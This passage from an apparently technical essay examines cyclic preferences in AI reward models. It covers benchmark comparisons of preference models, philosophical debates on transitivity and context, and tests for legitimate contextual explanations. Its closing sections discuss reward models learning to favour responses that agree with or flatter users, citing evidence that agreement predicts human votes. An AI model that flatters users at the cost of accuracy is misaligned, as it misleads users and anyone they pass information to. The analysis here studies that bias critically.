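A response with a high enough r then beats every member of any cycle. In theory, the cyclic part averages to zero over opponents, so r alone determines the ranking. For P, Q and R, whose log-odds around the cycle are 3, 3 and 1.5, r is 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the cyclic part is 2.5 in each comparison. In one trained model, however, Huang and colleagues found that the average vector was clearly nonzero, so the model's cyclic part probably contained some of the ranking. The size of that part therefore doesn't measure how circular people's preferences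 are.

### Do these models predict better?

Zhang and colleagues tested the general preference model on four sets of artificial preference cycles, which they built from a dataset that rates responses on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. The model, which is designed to represent cycles, predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. A Bradley-Terry model ranks the responses, and no ranking can get more than two of the three preferences in a cycle right.

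The results on standard benchmarks are less clear. The table gives accuracy for models trained on about 80,000 preference pairs, using the best vector length the researchers tried. The RewardBench figures come from Zhang and colleagues, whose study predates the hybrid model, and the RewardBench 2 figures from Huang and colleagues.

| Base model and benchmark | Bradley-Terry | General preference | Hybrid |
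|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters, RewardBench | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, RewardBench | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| Gemma, 2 billion, RewardBench 2 | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, RewardBench 2 | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The small model's large gain on RewardBench nearly disappears on the benchmark's successor, where the larger model gains nothing without the hybrid's ordinary utility. Even the hybrid's lead over Bradley-Terry is fragile, because it is about as large as the change Huang and colleagues saw when they removed the length-one constraint from a hybrid with longer vectors, which raised accuracy from 70.7% to 71.3%.

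These benchmarks also provide little evidence about circular preferences. RewardBench has one pair per prompt, and a single pair can't form a cycle, so any gain there must come from something else, such as easier training. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model picks a correct answer over wrong ones. Neither measures how well a model predicts new votes by people who disagree or waver, which would be the relevant test of a pair-dependent utility.

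Zhang and colleagues also trained language models on the scores and had GPT-4-Turbo compare their responses with its own. After three rounds, training on the general preference model gave higher win rates than training on Bradley-Terry in all four comparisons. But it also produced longer responses, and Bradley-Terry was ahead in all four after a correction for length. Huang and colleagues report that their hybrid, combined with a new training method, beats Bradley-Terry after the correction, again with language models as judges.

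### Different restrictions, different rankings

| Model | What it restricts | Scores new items? | Gives one ranking? | What it treats as the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient features | One set of weights and a fixed selection rule | Yes, from their features | Yes | The ranking on all features |
| CDM | Effects of alternatives add up | Only in versions with features | No | The choice from a given set |
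| Blade-chest | Short vectors | Only in versions with features | No | The result of a particular contest |
| General preference model | Short vectors and a shared network | Yes, from their text | No | The win probability for a pair |
| Hybrid model | The same, plus an ordinary utility | Yes, from their text | Yes, from the utility | The win probability for a pair |

A developer who has to choose one response needs a ranking, or at least a winner. If a model doesn't supply a ranking, the developer can use the Borda score or the von Neumann lottery, among other options. The two models that do supply one can rank responses differently given the same votes. For example, with weights of 1 for accuracy, 0.4 for clarity and 1.5 for brevity, P, Q and R still form a cycle when people use one feature at a time. The ranking on all features puts Q (4.2) above P (3.8), but the hybrid's ordinary utility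 puts P (−0.5) above Q (−0.6). Both models reproduce every win rate exactly, so more votes on these pairs would not settle which response is better.

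## When explaining a cycle by context is justified

Suppose clinicians choose medical answer A over B, lay adults choose B over C, and people in an emergency choose C over A. Few people would call these choices inconsistent. The argument for excusing the cycle has three premises:

1. Transitivity constrains only choices that people make in the same context.
2. People made the choices in the cycle in different contexts.
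3. The difference between the contexts is a reason to choose differently.

If all three are true, the cycle is not an inconsistency. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that the choices do not violate transitivity. Premise 3 is necessary because people can also choose differently for no good reason, for example because of the order in which they read the answers.

### Does transitivity apply across contexts?

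The conditional Bradley-Terry model assumes premise 1, since it places no constraints between contexts. There is also an independent case for the premise, based on a distinction that *Defending the transitivity of "better than" in the face of axiological relativity* (Bosco, 2020) takes from the philosopher Larry Temkin. A relation can be nontransitive in two ways. It may hold between A and B and between B and C but not between A and C, or there may be no single relation for transitivity to apply to. "Better for a clinician" and "better for someone in an emergency" are different relations, just as "taller in 2010" and "taller in 2020" are. If Ann was taller than Ben in 2010 and Ben was taller than Carl in 2020, it doesn't follow that Ann was taller than Carl in either year.

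Some value judgments, however, are meant to apply in all conceivable circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen called these basic and all others non-basic. Premise 1 is false for basic judgments. If someone claims that in all circumstances A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, they contradict themselves even if they make the three claims in three different places.

Pitis and colleagues apply Sen's distinction to language models and argue that many, perhaps most, comparisons of responses require non-basic judgments. The better answer may depend on the user's education for a technical question, or on where the user lives for a question about etiquette. Premise 1 is therefore reasonable for most preference data.

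### The triviality objection

Premise 2 is almost too easy to satisfy. No two choices happen at the same moment, and each choice in a cycle is between a different pair. If all these differences count as differences in context, no three choices share a context, and transitivity doesn't rule out any cycle.

We can prove this for choices between pairs by listing each option with the rival it faced, so that "A against B" and "A against C" are separate entries. If we then rank every entry people chose above every entry they rejected, we get a consistent order that agrees with every choice, whatever the choices were.

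John Broome discussed the problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using an example that Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, examines in detail. Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay home. He explains that staying home would look cowardly if he had turned down mountaineering, but not if he had turned down Rome. He therefore treats staying home as two different options. From best to worst, his order is:

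1. staying home when the alternative was Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying home when the alternative was mountaineering.

This order has no cycle. But if people may always split options like this, transitivity becomes an empty requirement. Broome suggested two ways to prevent that:

- Under the principle of individuation, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
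- Under the requirement of indifference, they may be different outcomes, but a person must be indifferent between them unless the difference makes a preference rational.

In a reward model that is linear in known features, the principle of individuation means leaving out any feature that gives no reason for a preference. The requirement of indifference keeps the feature but sets its weight to zero. Both rules give the same choice probabilities. If looking cowardly is no reason to prefer one outcome to another, Maurice's preferences are circular under both.

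Both rules imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves. Moderate Humeans think any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another. Broome argued that they therefore can't accept either rule, and that without one, their consistency requirement doesn't exclude any pattern of choices. In the introduction to his later collection *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) describes his target as the idea that reason can assess our means but not our ends.

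### Replies to Broome

According to Mamou, James Dreier thought Broome's rules demanded too much. For Dreier, Maurice is rational if he cares how staying home relates to the alternative of mountaineering. If he merely failed to notice the cycle, or noticed it and did not care, his preferences are irrational. To find out which is true, we can ask Maurice whether he would prefer staying home, with Rome as the alternative, to going mountaineering.

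Nobody can face that choice, because anyone choosing between home and mountaineering has mountaineering as the alternative. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome provisionally defines preferring A to B as being disposed to choose A when offered both. It is unclear what Maurice's imagined preference would mean under that definition. Preference data can't provide evidence of such a preference either, because an annotator cannot vote between "A as compared with B" and C.

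Mamou raises a different objection with a second character, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice. She doesn't mind looking cowardly. She loves skiing and Rome, but being in Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. Her explanation splits Rome, rather than home, into two options, so she may well fail Dreier's test even though her choices seem just as reasonable. We can't tell from the choices alone which option changed in value, just as we can't tell from pairwise votes whether B's presence raises A's utility or A's presence lowers B's.

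Philip Pettit argued that people care about an option's properties, such as being polite or looking cowardly, and that decision theory depends on everyday psychology to identify which properties matter. Mamou instead proposes a separate theory of how to describe a decision. Decision theory assumes that a description already includes everything the person cares about, and then tests whether the choices are consistent. Maurice may describe his decision with three options or with four, but he can't claim that both descriptions are complete.

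Mamou's reply doesn't specify how to choose a description, so the triviality problem remains. But it suggests a useful rule for data analysis, which is to decide what counts as context before looking at the choices. Opponents of transitivity also face the triviality problem, because Fosgerau and Rehbeck's nontransitive model fits any choices until they restrict it.

### Choices that depend on the menu

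Ignoring the alternatives on offer altogether would be too strict. In one of Sen's examples, a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You choose a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples, you politely take the small one. These choices are sensible even though they form a cycle.

A simple rule can explain these choices without making transitivity untestable. Suppose the big apple, the orange and the small apple have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and that the larger of two similar things loses 3 units of utility because taking it is rude. A guest then chooses the big apple over the orange 73.1% of the time, and the orange over the small apple equally often. When the choice is between the two apples, the big apple's utility falls to 0, so the guest chooses the small one 73.1% of the time. The rule also predicts that a guest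 offered a large and a small orange will usually take the small one, unless the large one's utility is more than 3 units higher before this loss. If guests readily took the large orange, that would count against the explanation.

A menu can also carry information. In an example by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but chooses steak when it also offers frog's legs. The frog's legs suggest that the kitchen is good enough to cook steak well. The diner cares about the quality of the kitchen, which doesn't depend on the menu.

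Something similar can happen when annotators compare responses. Suppose an annotator with no medical training likes answer A until they see it beside answer C, which warns that the symptom may indicate a heart attack. The warning is a reason to think worse of A, and it would also have been one when the annotator compared A with B. Showing the annotator all three answers before any vote should therefore remove a cycle caused by such information. Politeness, by contrast, should rarely matter in annotation, because nobody is left with the rejected response.

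The salient-feature model also makes utility depend on the alternatives, but in that model the resulting cycles count as distortions. A cycle is therefore justified only if the alternative provides a reason for the choice, rather than just affecting it.

### Reasons and frames

Premise 3 excludes differences in choice caused by a frame, a feature of the presentation that changes what a person chooses without giving a reason for the change. In a 2008 paper on choice with frames, Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein described each decision by a set of options and a frame, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. One way to remove the frame is to collect every option that a person would choose from the set under at least one frame. If someone always takes the first satisfactory item on a list, trying every order would reveal all the satisfactory items.

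What counts as a frame isn't always obvious. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the certain outcome was described as 400 deaths, most preferred the gamble. Researchers usually call this an inconsistency, because 200 people live in either version. Mamou notes that this assumes people care only about the number of lives and deaths, and so see no difference between being saved and not dying. The assumption is plausible, but the choices don't establish it.

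Fitting a model also can't show whether a cycle comes from reasons or from a bias. Suppose three answers are equally good and the answer shown first gains h = 1. If A always appears first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, the first answer in each pair wins 73.1% of the time. The medical example has the same win rates when each group judges only its own pair, but there the cycle comes from reasons rather than from the order of the answers.

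The same goes for a single interaction coefficient. Let z be a yes/no variable recorded with each comparison of A and B, and fit

log-odds(A over B) = β₀ + β₁z.

Suppose A wins 500 of 1,000 comparisons when z = 0 and 731 of 1,000 when z = 1. The estimate of β₁ is 1.0, with a standard error of about 0.1. β₁ reflects a reason to prefer A, the technical answer, if z records that the asker is a clinician, but a position bias if z records that A appeared first. The data and the likelihood function are the same in both cases, so the estimate, its standard error and any significance test are too.

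More data can show which answers an effect favours, which helps to identify a bias that we already understand. For example, a position bias should favour whichever answer comes first, whereas being a clinician should increase a person's preference only for technical answers. But some biases, such as a preference for answers that flatter the reader, depend on content just as reasons do.

### Counting only preferences that hold across conditions

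In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to assess people's welfare from choices that change with the circumstances. They call a circumstance an ancillary condition if it may affect a choice but the analyst treats it as irrelevant to welfare. The analyst ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

The person's ranking cannot contain a cycle. Suppose it put A above B, B above C and C above A. When all three are available, the person could not choose any of them, because each has another ranked above it. But they have to choose something. The proof therefore assumes that the analyst also has data on what the person chooses from all three.

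Preference datasets often contain only pairs, so they don't meet this assumption. If order is the only ancillary condition, for example, the rule accepts the cycles that Xu and colleagues found on instructions where swapping the responses didn't reverse any preference.

The rule can also leave many options unranked. Suppose A's utility exceeds B's by 0.3 and the position effect is h = 0.5. A wins 69.0% of the time when it comes first and 45.0% when it comes second. Even a version of the rule that required only a majority under each order would not rank the two. A Bradley-Terry model with a position term would recover the gap of 0.3, but it assumes that the position effect is the same for every pair. Each added ancillary condition can reveal another conflict, so a more thorough study can produce a less complete ranking.

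A preference can be unsound even if it holds across conditions. If annotators never notice a subtle error in answer A, they may prefer it under every condition tested. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. This could solve the problem, but the evidence has to come from something other than the choices.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a more basic objection in 2016, arguing that much of behavioural welfare economics assumes each person has an inner rational agent whose preferences do not depend on context, and that there is little support in psychology for such an agent. If they are right, removing every frame might leave no preference to discover. That seems more likely for a choice between two similar poems than for a choice between correct and incorrect medical advice.

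For preference models, the main difficulty is deciding which conditions are ancillary. If the analyst treats the asker's profession as ancillary, clinicians' preference for A conflicts with lay adults' preference for B, and the rule ranks neither answer above the other. If the profession is part of the context, each group gets its own ranking. The analyst must make this decision before applying the rule, so the rule can't establish premise 3.

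### How many orders does an explanation need?

One response to the triviality objection is to allow explanations by context but count how many preference orders they need. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider a person who chooses one option from every subset of N options. They look for the smallest number of orders such that each choice is the best available option according to at least one of them. One order is the standard case of rational choice, and an explanation explains less as it needs more orders.

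Explaining a person's choices among N options never takes more than N − 1 orders. If b is an option they don't choose from the full list, we can make one order for every other option a, with a first and b second. When the person chooses a from some set, the order with a first explains it. When they choose b, the set must be missing some option x, because they don't choose b from the full list. The order that puts x first then makes b the best option available.

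N − 1 orders can explain any pattern of choices among N options, so an explanation that uses that many provides no evidence. Kalai and colleagues prove that as N grows, almost every possible pattern needs all N − 1 orders. Their proof implies that with 20 options, fewer than 0.2% of patterns can be explained with fewer than 19 orders. A pattern that needs only two or three is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance.

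The table shows how many orders some recognisable ways of choosing need when there are 1,000 options.

| Way of choosing | Orders needed |
|---|---|
| Always the best by one criterion | 1 |
| One criterion if frog's legs are on the menu, another if not | 2 |
| Always the second-best | 10 |
| Always the median, from sets with an odd number of options | About 810 to 970 |
| Almost any arbitrary pattern | 999 |

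The number of orders needed to explain a person's choices doesn't always match how reasonable those choices are. Sen describes a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy, and Daniel McFadden describes diners who order the second-cheapest wine because they suspect that the cheapest is undrinkable. Each explanation fits in a sentence, but the number of orders grows with the length of the list. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is crude, and they suggest that the frog's-legs explanation is appealing partly because it is easy to describe when each order applies.

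For pairwise comparisons, only the rule for switching between orders matters. If the analyst can assign each pair to whichever order fits, two orders can explain any pattern of choice, because an order and its reverse rank each pair in opposite ways. Ten responses form 45 pairs, which gives about 35 trillion possible patterns. A single order allows one in 9.7 million of these. If one order applies to pairs that include a particular response and the other applies to the remaining pairs, two orders allow at most one in 19,000, which is still a strong restriction.

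### Contexts as model capacity

A statistical model's capacity is, roughly, the range of patterns it can fit. Adding contexts to a preference model increases its capacity much as adding orders does. With ten responses, five contexts are enough to fit any set of 45 pairwise win rates strictly between 0% and 100%, if the analyst controls which pairs are judged in which context. The analyst can split the 45 pairs into five chains of nine, each running through all ten responses. If people in each context judge only the pairs in a different chain, no context contains a closed loop of comparisons, so the conditional Bradley-Terry model can match every win rate exactly.

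If people in every context judge all 45 pairs instead, there are 225 win rates but still only 45 free parameters. The same model could easily fail to fit these win rates, so a good fit would be evidence for it. The number of contexts matters less than the number of pairs people compare in each one.

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks could learn to reproduce randomly assigned labels on their training images almost perfectly. A network given a long description of the context could likewise memorise the votes in a cycle, so its fit to those votes would be weak evidence that the context explains them.

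### Tests for a legitimate context

Four tests can help separate useful explanations from empty ones. The table applies them to three contexts: whether the asker is a clinician or a layperson, which response appears first, and whether the user states an opinion in the prompt.

| Test | Clinician or layperson | Order of presentation | User's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the context fixed before the pair is chosen? | Yes | No | Yes |
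| Does it recur, or can comparisons be pooled? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it predict held-out choices? | Yes, if the difference extends to new pairs | Yes, if the bias is stable | Yes, if people tend to favour agreement |
| Does the chooser endorse its effect on reflection? | Usually | Rarely | Depends on the task |

**The context should be fixed before the pair.** This test guards against explanations like Maurice's, where the context partly describes the pair. Whether the asker is a clinician and what opinion the user states are both fixed before any response exists. But whether a response comes first depends on the pair, since there must be another response for it to come before.

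A context that comes before the pair may still be unevenly distributed across pairs, for example if a developer sends the comparison of A with B only to clinicians. Data collection records can reveal this, as can a statistical test of whether some contexts appear more often with some pairs. But requiring the context to come before the pair is too strict for Sen's fruit example, where the politeness of a choice depends on the pair. Such cases need a rule that also applies to other pairs.

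If a context occurs only once, an explanation that refers to it cannot be refuted. "The annotator voted differently at 2:03 on Tuesday" could be true, but nobody can check it against other votes from that moment. Exact prompts seldom repeat, so most contexts have to be grouped with others that share their features. An analyst can pool clinicians' votes across many medical questions, or prompts that state an opinion across many topics. Order of presentation is the easiest context to pool because every comparison has one.

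**Held-out choices.** A context explanation should predict votes that the analyst did not use to fit the model. For a cycle among three options, the most relevant votes are those on the third pair within a single context. If most clinicians choose A over B and B over C, the conditional model predicts that most will also choose A over C. If most choose C over A instead, the cycle exists among clinicians too, so the difference between clinicians and other people does not explain it.

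Statistical tests can show whether including a context improves predictions by more than sampling error would explain, but not whether that context should affect the choice. When position bias is strong, for example, the order in which responses are shown predicts votes well. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. A reward model that learned to favour agreement would therefore predict held-out votes from the same source well.

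**Endorsement on reflection.** We can tell people how a context affected their choices and ask whether they think it should have. A clinician who learns that they prefer technical answers because of their training will probably stand by the preference, but few people would defend choosing an answer because it was on the left. This question resembles Dreier's question to Maurice, but it is easier to answer because it doesn't require an impossible choice.

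The user's opinion is the hardest case. Suppose a user writes that they believe the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If they want to know whether this is true, their belief is no reason to prefer a response that agrees, but it may be a reason to prefer one that explains where the myth comes from. The same statement of belief can therefore justify one effect of context and not another. If the user wants a debate speech arguing that the wall is visible, agreement is part of the task.

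A survey can measure how many people endorse an effect, and repeating it with different wording can show whether their answers are stable, but surveys can't settle whether endorsement is enough. Some users may say, after careful thought, that they would rather read a flattering falsehood than a correction. Dreier's standard would probably accept that preference, whereas under Broome's it would depend on whether flattery makes the preference rational. Whose reflection counts is also a normative question, since the annotator, the user and anyone the user later misinforms may disagree. The user's own verdict seems sufficient for taste in style, but the request provides a better standard for a factual question, because the user asked what is true.

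Whether agreement with the user is a legitimate reason or a bias determines what a developer should do with its fitted coefficient. Suppose accuracy adds 0.7 to a response's utility and agreement adds 1. An inaccurate response that agrees then has a 57.4% chance of beating an accurate one that disagrees. If agreement is a legitimate reason, the developer should leave the model as it is. If it is a bias, the developer can set the agreement term to zero when scoring responses, as with a position effect, and the accurate response wins 66.8% of the time. To estimate the two weights separately, the developer needs comparisons in which accuracy and agreement don't always favor different responses, such as two responses that both agree with the user but differ in accuracy.
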